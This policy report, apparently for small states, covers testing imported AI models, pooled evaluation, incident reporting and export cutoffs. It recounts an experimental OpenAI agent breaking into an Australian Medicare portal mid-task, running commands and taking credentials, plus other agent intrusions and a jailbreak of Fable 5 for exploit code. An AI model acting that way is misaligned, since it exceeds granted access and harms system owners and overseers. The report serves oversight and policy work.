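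The figure of 7.85 reflects the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power"). To tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%, the team needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 tests per version. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430, and telling 10% from 20% takes about 200. A small team can therefore catch an update that makes a product fail much more often, but will often miss one that makes it slightly worse.

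It can manage with fewer consultations by testing both versions on the same ones, because only the consultations where the versions differ then affect the comparison. Suppose that in 2.5% of consultations the new version fails where the old one succeeded, and in 0.5% it succeeds where the old one failed. The failure rate still rises from 2% to 4%, but about 590 consultations are enough to detect the increase. This is a good reason to save recordings, with patients' permission, instead of collecting new ones for every update.

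#### What the tests cost

Suppliers charge for hosted models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 for every million tokens the model reads and $25 for every million it writes. If a consultation and the program's instructions come to 6,000 tokens, and the note and the model's reasoning come to 2,000, each test costs 8 cents. Suppose also that doctors cost $80 an hour and need ten minutes per note, as in the Opus 4.6 example.

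| Test | Notes to mark | Doctors' time | Doctors' cost | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 consultations, one doctor marks each note | 300 | 50 hours | $4,000 | $24 |
| 300 consultations, two doctors mark each note | 300 | 100 hours | $8,000 | $24 |
| Old and new versions on the same 590 consultations | 1,180 | 197 hours | $15,700 | $94 |
| Old and new versions on 1,140 different consultations each | 2,280 | 380 hours | $30,400 | $182 |

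Doctors account for more than 99% of the cost in every row. Small languages often need more tokens for the same sentence, and newer models have different prices, but even fees ten times as high would be a small part of the bill. Fifty hours of work from the hospital's doctors would therefore help the ministry far more than free credits from a developer, which would save it very little.

The ministry must also pay its own team. Five people at $120,000 each cost $600,000 a year and have about 8,000 working hours. If they spend half of those hours on testing, and each product takes 250 hours to set up and test plus 40 hours for each rerun, they can cover nine new products that each change four times a year. A health service of any size buys more than nine products, so the team has to choose the ones whose mistakes would do the most harm.

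### Using a second model as the marker

Many testers save money by having another AI model mark the answers. But for a small country, that model may be weakest in the language the team most needs to test.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, shows one way to check an AI judge. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers, 5% of the total, as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, using nearly the same instructions as the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agreement between the annotators and GPT-4o averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, 0.64 means that they agreed on 82% of answers. The researchers think many of the disagreements were borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised the score only to 0.67, so a fair number must have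 been clear disagreements.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examined whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same material in different languages. Across five models, agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on a similar scale, and it was especially poor in languages with little training text. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Current judges may well be more consistent, but a team would need to check this for Dhivehi.

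A judge that misses failures also increases the number of tests needed. If it notices only 70% of failures, 300 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of about 1.4% on the failure rate, and the team needs about 430 to lower that limit to 1%. A sensible compromise is to let the judge mark everything, then have people check every failure it reports and a random sample of the passes. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends human marking of at least a sample in each language, with a record of how the markers were chosen and what they knew about the subject. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether a note is misleading, so the team should measure how often they do before blaming the model.

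### Free tools and Singapore's pilots

The team doesn't have to write its own testing software, because the UK AI Security Institute released its tool, Inspect, for free in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of questions with correct answers or marking instructions, a procedure that puts the questions to the model, and a scorer that marks the replies. To test a new model, the team usually changes only the model's name. Inspect also keeps a full log, so a doctor can later read the exact answer behind a mark. Using Inspect requires someone who can write a little Python, a common programming language.

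Singapore published Project Moonshot the same month. It also runs sets of questions and records the results, and people who don't program can use its web page to start a test or try to provoke a bad answer. Vij and colleagues put the prompts from their ten-language exercise on Moonshot's public site. A health ministry in Nairobi can therefore rerun the Kiswahili prompts on a model it is about to buy, but developers can also train on them.

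Neither tool can define what counts as a good answer for a particular service. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a government-backed body that promotes AI testing, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's digital regulator, ran a pilot in 2025 to address this. They matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including Changi General Hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs tested working applications rather than models on their own, and often had to create their own test data because existing benchmarks did not fit. Singapore followed the pilot with a standing programme of the same kind.

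This is probably the easiest part of Singapore's work for another small country to copy on a smaller scale. A ministry could match one hospital with a university department and publish what they learn. Singapore's supply of testing firms would be harder to copy. Where a vendor chooses and pays its own tester, the ministry also needs to see the full results, since a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

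### What existing institutes spend

Singapore set up its institute in 2024 by giving the role to an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened two years earlier with S$50 million. If that money covers five years, it comes to S$10 million a year, and the centre also does research unrelated to testing AI models. In late 2024 IMDA ran an event in which about 50 people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in their own languages. Singapore's institute has since led two international tests.

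Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and a plan to open in early 2026. Spread over four years, the funding comes to about A$7.5 million a year, which would pay for fewer than 40 people at A$200,000 each. The government wants the institute to test models, watch for harm to users, and advise ministers and regulators. Existing regulators will still enforce the law. Australian researchers took part in international tests before the government announced the institute, so a country does not need a new agency to join these tests.

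The UK AI Security Institute is at the upper end of the comparison. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and by December it had tested over 30 models. It covers cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, which are areas a small team should leave alone.

Britain spends about £1 per resident per year. At that rate, the clinic's country of one million people would have £1 million, enough for a team of five and the doctors' time in the table. But it would get less than a seventieth of the British institute's results, because some costs don't shrink with population. A simulated company network costs as much to build in Malé as in London, and even a small country needs at least one full specialist in biological weapons.

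### The joint tests

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have published the results of three joint tests. The first, on one of Meta's Llama models, was mainly a trial of how the members could work together.

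#### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which covered ten languages. The testers began with 699 English prompts: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, 148 about private information, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though only part of the set for some languages. Singapore's staff then ran the prompts in every language on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, which were both old by the time the full report appeared in January 2026. A third model judged the answers. Each institute checked the judge's marks in one to three languages, and where a person and the judge disagreed, the person's mark counted.

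Vij and colleagues report that one model gave acceptable answers over 80% of the time and the other over 60%. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override the models' instructions and strongest for intellectual property. Some odd behaviour doesn't show up in the averages. In Malay and Cantonese, the models drifted into similar languages. In five languages, including Kiswahili and Mandarin, they sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Nonsense and invented text were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

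With 100 prompts in a category, the exercise could reliably detect a fall in acceptable answers from 90% to 75%, but not a much smaller one. Over all 699 prompts, it could detect a fall of about five percentage points. Most of the results also come from a single run. The comparison between languages is therefore informative for the whole set, but a small difference within one category, such as between Korean and French on violent crime, may be noise.

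Testers disagreed, and some annotators changed their own marks when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes had to debate what "safe" meant, and they added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither choice. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models often avoided blunt refusals because they would have been impolite, which made refusals harder to recognise. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan the Japanese one on slightly different computer set-ups, to see how much the set-up affected the results. Most languages had only a few annotators, so anyone planning a similar test in Icelandic should budget for two or more people per answer, at least on a sample.

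#### Agents, and who ran the test

The third exercise tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two changes that followed from the language exercise. The testers used two AI judges instead of one, and they translated the instructions to the model and the judges as well as the tasks. Singapore again ran the tests on Moonshot, while France and South Korea ran their own variations.

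Kenya did more in this exercise than in the previous one, in which it mainly marked answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and marked the Kiswahili data, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. They also co-authored the results. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, and the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

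Adan and colleagues distinguish deciding what to test from controlling the computers, money and model access a test needs. Among the 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that they examined, those that designed their own tests but relied on others' resources never achieved more than partial independence. Credits from a cloud company are a typical example of such resources, since the company can stop them. The sample is small, covers only well-documented projects, and includes two that did not need to run a model. Adan and colleagues also accept that Kenya might have been able to repeat the agent test by itself.

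For the smallest states, a role like Kenya's may still be worthwhile. Kenya supplied four of the 46 people credited in the language report and got a Kiswahili test that would have cost it much more alone. The Maldives would gain from the same arrangement in Dhivehi, even if every computer were in Singapore. It should ask for a copy of the prompts and answers, the right to publish its own results, and instructions for repeating the test. Without these, it could not check the next version of a model unless Singapore also wanted to.

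### Sharing a team

Suppose a country working alone would spend $600,000 on its team and $150,000 on writing and marking local questions. If eight countries share the team, each pays $75,000 for it and $150,000 for local work, a total of $225,000 instead of $750,000. Meetings and travel would use up some of the saving. Adding more countries soon saves little more, because each country still has to pay for its own local work.

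Small states can already arrange this through the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 members that Singapore helped to set up at the United Nations in 1992. Through the forum's digital branch, Singapore worked with Rwanda to compile IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which 24 countries helped to shape. Members said their main difficulties were money, small markets, data and expertise. They asked for shared principles and for tools to apply them. Estonia's economics ministry wanted whatever small states build to be open-source and reusable across borders.

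The Playbook collects examples of national practice but does not create a testing service or a fund. It dates from September 2024, before most governments had to think about agents. IMDA calls it a living document, so the forum could add a shared library of test questions to it at little cost. A question about drug doses written for Fiji would need only light editing for Samoa, but a question about tenancy law would have to be written from scratch.

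#### Four regions

Since 2017, an office of the Caribbean Public Health Agency has reviewed medicines for small states in the region, which then make their own decisions. A similar office for AI could test a product once in Caribbean English and send the results to a dozen governments. Most of these countries share an official language, so they could also share much of the marking, although each would still have to cover its own creole and law.

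Pooling would save less in the Pacific. The University of the South Pacific, which 12 island governments own jointly, could house a team and its computers. But Vanuatu has more than 100 languages and Papua New Guinea has over 800, and no shared office can supply speakers of all of them. A Pacific team would have to begin with the few languages in which governments deliver services.

In Africa, researchers have gone further than governments in testing models. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects, four of which had leaders outside Africa. One of the 12, AfroBench, tests models in 64 African languages. According to Adan and colleagues, its researchers designed the tests but could not run or sustain them without resources that others controlled. An African government that wants lasting tests in its languages might do better to pay an existing group for five years than to found an institute.

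The Nordic and Baltic countries have more money and closer ties. On 6 November 2026 a forum in Copenhagen agreed 17 recommendations and presented them to ministers and officials. According to New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026), the five that the forum highlighted include reducing critical dependencies, sharing proven health-care tools across borders and aligning regulation, but not a shared evaluator. Still, if a Danish hospital sent its test results along with a tool, an Icelandic hospital could concentrate on testing it in Icelandic. The recommendations came from round tables of officials, executives and researchers and do not bind any government.

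### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal on frontier AI. The official list of supporters in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) therefore correctly mentions 20 countries, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly mentions 22 leaders.

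The signatories include Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Bahrain and Singapore, but not New Zealand or any Caribbean or Pacific island state. The United States, China, Britain and France, which have most of the developers and several of the best evaluators, did not sign either. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

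Small states have the most to gain from the second of the call's three points, that governments should ensure countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The signatories also want companies to let qualified evaluators examine models before release, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

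The promise on evaluation is vague. "Access" could mean reading a public summary, seeing confidential results or having the right to request a test in Dhivehi, and these would cost very different amounts. The signatories did not say who would pay. Hindustan Times notes that the call is not binding and creates no agency or testing regime.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison or billion-dollar penalties for those responsible. That might well work faster, but a small importer would still have to wait for Brussels or Washington to act, and it would not produce any tests in small languages.

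#### What has followed

Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will study how to make AI safer to use and what international mechanisms might help. Romania, which was not on the original list, took part and offered to share its experience of security threats.

A separate appeal from Paris on 9 November, which Finland supports, is more practical. Seven companies signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. An official in Malé could use such a directory as soon as it opened. However, the French announcement set no timetable and no penalty for companies that contribute nothing. It also lists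 tests that large evaluators already run, and a directory of those tests would not cover drug doses or tenancy law.

Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes an exchange of testing practice between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway. Other small countries might want the same kind of help as Norway, which has 5.6 million people, but the agreement covers only Norway and the UK.

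As of early December, the call had led to meetings and plans for expert work, but not to a testing service that a small state could use. A signatory such as Iceland could check at little cost whether the promise will be kept by asking the network to include Icelandic in its next joint test. Iceland would have to supply its own translators and annotators, which Kenya did with four people.

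## Learning of incidents and responding to them

Even careful testing misses some faults, and buyers' tests don't cover agents that nobody in the country bought. A government therefore needs to hear quickly when a foreign model has caused trouble and have someone ready to respond. Australia has a national cyber agency and an AI safety institute, yet in 2026 its leaders took three months to learn that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

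### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release, without all the safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The model first tried unsuccessfully to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Some reports give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in California.

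Medicare is Australia's public health insurance. Researchers used the portal to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI said in a statement on 28 September that the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files to it and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Most of the statement appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system, which the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had not compromised.

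OpenAI's agents had also visited three other public bodies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described those visits as "entirely normal" when the government first disclosed the breach. But four days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from one of the three, the Victorian health department, and that it did not know how much of this data the department had meant to make available.

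Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted a search through billions of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but the government got no formal notice for another week, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

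At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister responsible admitted that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, began checking its claims after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, when the agency also told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

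Even then, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later. The government closed the portal and moved its data to a better-protected site.

### Where the time went

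| Period | Who did not know | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI and Australia | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | Australia's senior offices | 9 |

A legal deadline would have shortened only the second period, because a company cannot report an incident before noticing it. With 72 hours to report, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. A better inbox would have saved about another week. Shortening the first and longest period depends on developers watching their agents as they work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected this activity and called in staff at once. It has also cut off live internet access in these research environments, so agents there now see only stored copies of web pages.

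Website owners can also look for intruders, and Albanese's inquiry was to examine why Australia's security agencies had missed this one. At a minimum, owners should keep their logs long enough to check a developer's later account of an incident. A server that kept logs for 90 days would have begun deleting that morning's records on 17 September, five days before OpenAI's briefing.

### Why nobody faced prosecution

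When Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach, he said there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation. They told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they saw no need for further action. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the police did not say so and no court has considered the question.

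A prosecutor would have struggled to prove intent. Computer-crime laws usually punish a person who knowingly enters a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) see the same problem in the main American computer-crime statute, which requires proof of intentional access.

But the police never considered intent, because no agency filed a complaint. Services Australia, as the victim, could have filed one. A government that wants the option of prosecuting should decide beforehand which official refers such cases to the police.

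### Australia's rapid review

Prime Minister Albanese set up a taskforce led by his department. On 10 November the government published the taskforce's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not released the full report, citing national security, so outsiders cannot see the reasoning behind the recommendations.

The government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age, the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government quickly of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

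Some of the recommendations commit the government to less than the headlines suggested. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarises a report in the Guardian, explains that the taskforce asked the government only to *consider* mandatory reporting. It also asked the government to consider six duties for AI companies:

- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
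- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation
- publish a safety framework
- respond when standards and rules change

Albanese has gone beyond the recommendation on reporting. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, says that Australia will introduce the reporting duty, which would cover cyber incidents and cases in which an AI system does not behave as intended.

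On criminal law, officials are so far required only to consider the options. One is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm, which would remove the main difficulty in the Medicare case. Australia has used a similar design against foreign bribery since 2024. If someone bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is liable unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Courts can draw on long experience of good anti-bribery procedures, but they would have much less to guide them in deciding what steps are reasonable for the developer of an experimental agent.

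None of this binds companies yet, because the regulator's powers, the penalties and the reporting duty depend on a bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027. As of 10 November, the government expected to publish details of its national AI standards, which the bill would put into law, by the end of 2026. It had not said how long companies would have to report an incident. Albanese had promised the standards in July, before anyone in the government knew of the breach, so the incident strengthened an existing plan.

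### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule must specify who reports, what counts as an incident, how soon the report is due, who receives it, what protection the reporter gets, and who must then act on it. The Medicare case went wrong on nearly all of these points.

No Australian rule required OpenAI to report the breach. The duty to report belongs with the developer, because only the developer could connect an intruder in Canberra's systems with a test in California. It should apply even when someone else is running the model. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Deployers should also report faults in products that people use every day, because a doctor, for example, will see an invented sentence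 in a medical note long before the developer does.

Existing laws define an incident narrowly. California already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met these laws' shared definition. The EU's rule covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the law covered that break-in but may not cover future ones.

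The Medicare breach injured nobody and exposed no patient records, so a definition of an incident based on damage would probably miss it. A better definition would cover any case in which an agent got past an access control or used credentials that nobody had given it, whatever it then found. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also includes near misses among the incidents companies should have to report.

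Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, and the EU requires a report "without undue delay". The starting point matters as much as the length, because if the period begins only when a company is certain of the facts, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. OpenAI has admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The period should begin when staff have good reason to suspect an incident, and the company should send a short first notice followed by a fuller report.

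The first notice of an incident will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Anyone who receives such a notice should change the affected passwords immediately, whatever it says about them.

OpenAI sensibly emailed Services Australia, the agency that owned the website, but used its address for the general public. The agency then handled the email much like any other tip. It confirmed the flaw and started repairs, but took five days to tell the Cyber Security Centre, which could have warned other agencies. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, has separately rated the agency's handling of cyber incidents as only partly effective.

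Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise silence, especially if the incident might be a crime. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI rule could set similar limits, and it should leave victims free to claim compensation.

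### What a small state could copy cheaply

A small state can start with a named contact point that has one telephone number and one email address, both answered every day. The desk that already handles cyber incidents could run it. The address should be easy to find, and a free internet standard lets any public website publish it in a small file. An address alone is not enough, since Services Australia had one too, so the contact point also needs a rule that any credible report of an AI agent inside a government system reaches a named senior official the same day.

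The state could then write to the main developers and propose a standing agreement of a page or two. The agreement should cover the developer's models wherever they act, including in tests. An incident clause in a purchasing contract would not have helped Australia, because the agent was not working for Services Australia. The developer would promise to telephone within 72 hours, keep its records of the incident, answer follow-up questions and send the state a copy of any report on the incident that it gives a larger regulator. The state would promise to keep technical details confidential until the flaw was fixed.

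Both sides should exchange names and telephone numbers in advance, so that an official can call back and confirm that an alarming email is genuine. They should also agree on when each may announce an incident. Ministers' staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

Someone must also be able to act on the call. Many small states have a computer emergency response team, though it may have only a few people. The team can take a website offline, save the logs, change the passwords and ask other agencies whether they run the same software. It may need a larger neighbour's help to work out exactly what an intruder did. Pacific governments already have a network for such contact, the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, whose members include Australia and New Zealand.

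If Australia had already had these three things, OpenAI would have had to call by Saturday 15 August. The official on duty would have called back to check, had the portal taken offline and told the minister that evening. The government would have known 57 days after the intrusion instead of 92. That would still have been late, but nearly all of the delay would have been because OpenAI itself was slow to notice the intrusion.

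The same desk can also pass reports in the other direction. If a clinic finds that its program has started giving made-up drug doses, the desk can tell the vendor, ask the developer whether other customers have seen the fault, and warn every hospital that lists the same model among its products. A clinic acting alone might reach only the vendor's help line.

### Three objections

Data breach figures suggest that a small office may be able to read all the incident reports that companies and hospitals send it. Organisations in Australia reported 1,113 breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to ANAO. At the same rate per person, a country of one million people would get about 40 reports a year. AI reports could be far more numerous if developers had to report every failed attempt by an agent to get past access controls. The agents' failed attempts at the health institute belong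 in a periodic summary, while an agent that gets through justifies a telephone call.

A small state has little legal power to make a company in San Francisco report anything, but the largest developers have said they are willing to report. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australia's parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and other countries. ČT24 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report.

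Kwon was apologising at the time, and supporting a law that does not yet exist requires nothing of a company. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that it would have notified Australia "within a matter of days or sooner", but Anthropic did not find a January intrusion by one of its own models until August. Still, Kwon's mention of other countries gives Iceland or the Maldives a good reason to write to OpenAI now and ask for the same treatment. A developer already preparing a report for Brussels or Canberra can send them a copy with little extra work. An international institution of the kind Finland and Norway want governments to explore might eventually collect such reports for everyone.

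Incident reporting, whether voluntary or mandatory, works only with developers that are willing to admit what happened. A criminal who uses an altered open-weight model to break into a hospital will not report the attack, so the hospital still has to monitor its own network.

The last objection, that Australia is overreacting to an incident that did very little harm, is a weak argument against a reporting duty. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and Marles said that the government had since published the information the agent took. But the agent ran commands on a government server, and the government learned of this only because OpenAI chose to send an email. The next server might hold patients' records, and a near miss lets a government find problems, such as an inbox that nobody checks at weekends, before they lead to serious harm. The objection is stronger against a new regulator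 and a new criminal offence, which cost much more and which a single intrusion into an old statistics website does little to justify, though Australia has other reasons for wanting both. A country with three AI specialists could set up the telephone line first and wait to see how Australia's regulator performs.

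## Keeping services running when access is withdrawn

The US government cut off every foreign user of two American models three days after their release. A small importing country can do very little to prevent such an order, but it can decide in advance what its hospitals and offices will use the day after a cutoff and how much to spend on preparing.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government.

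At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June in Washington (9:21 a.m. on Saturday in New Zealand), Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

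Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. It is doubtful that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives, some from Anthropic's competitor Google, also asked Lutnick to lift the ban.

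On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that all of them were in the United States.

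Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got a promise of access "as quickly as possible" but no date. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, sending them to Opus 4.8 instead. A software company in Wellington that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had good reason to test it again after it returned.

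According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Such a review would have given American diplomats a chance to ask how the order would affect allies.

### When using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls usually apply to things that leave a country. But if a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to an Icelandic engineer working there, American law can treat this as a "deemed export" to Iceland. Lutnick's letter went further by treating a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as a release of the model itself.

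Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this. A user in Reykjavik sends and receives only text, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated the remote use of software as not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which the department would hardly need if it already had that power. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his order also covered New Zealand and the Maldives.

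The department's best reply probably involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, then access is arguably a slow way of handing the model over. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer something like the source code from it.

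An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. He did not concede that the department lacked the power to impose the controls.

For an importer, the legal argument matters less than whether access ends before a court can rule. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same evening. Other suppliers would almost certainly do the same, and a court case takes much longer than 18 days. The government also kept its influence over releases after June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic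 and OpenAI.

### What users abroad lost

The most specific account is *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), in which khanmjk, a paying customer in South Africa, describes opening Anthropic's programming tool on 13 June to run a personal test on Fable 5 and finding a message that the model was unavailable. Two other sources describe effects on businesses without naming any. The New Zealand law firm Hudson Gavin Martin writes in *Global AI shut down* (HGM Legal, 2026) that some businesses had lost a tool that had become essential to their products, and B2B News' *The kill switch is real* lists New Zealand banks, law firms and software companies among those affected.

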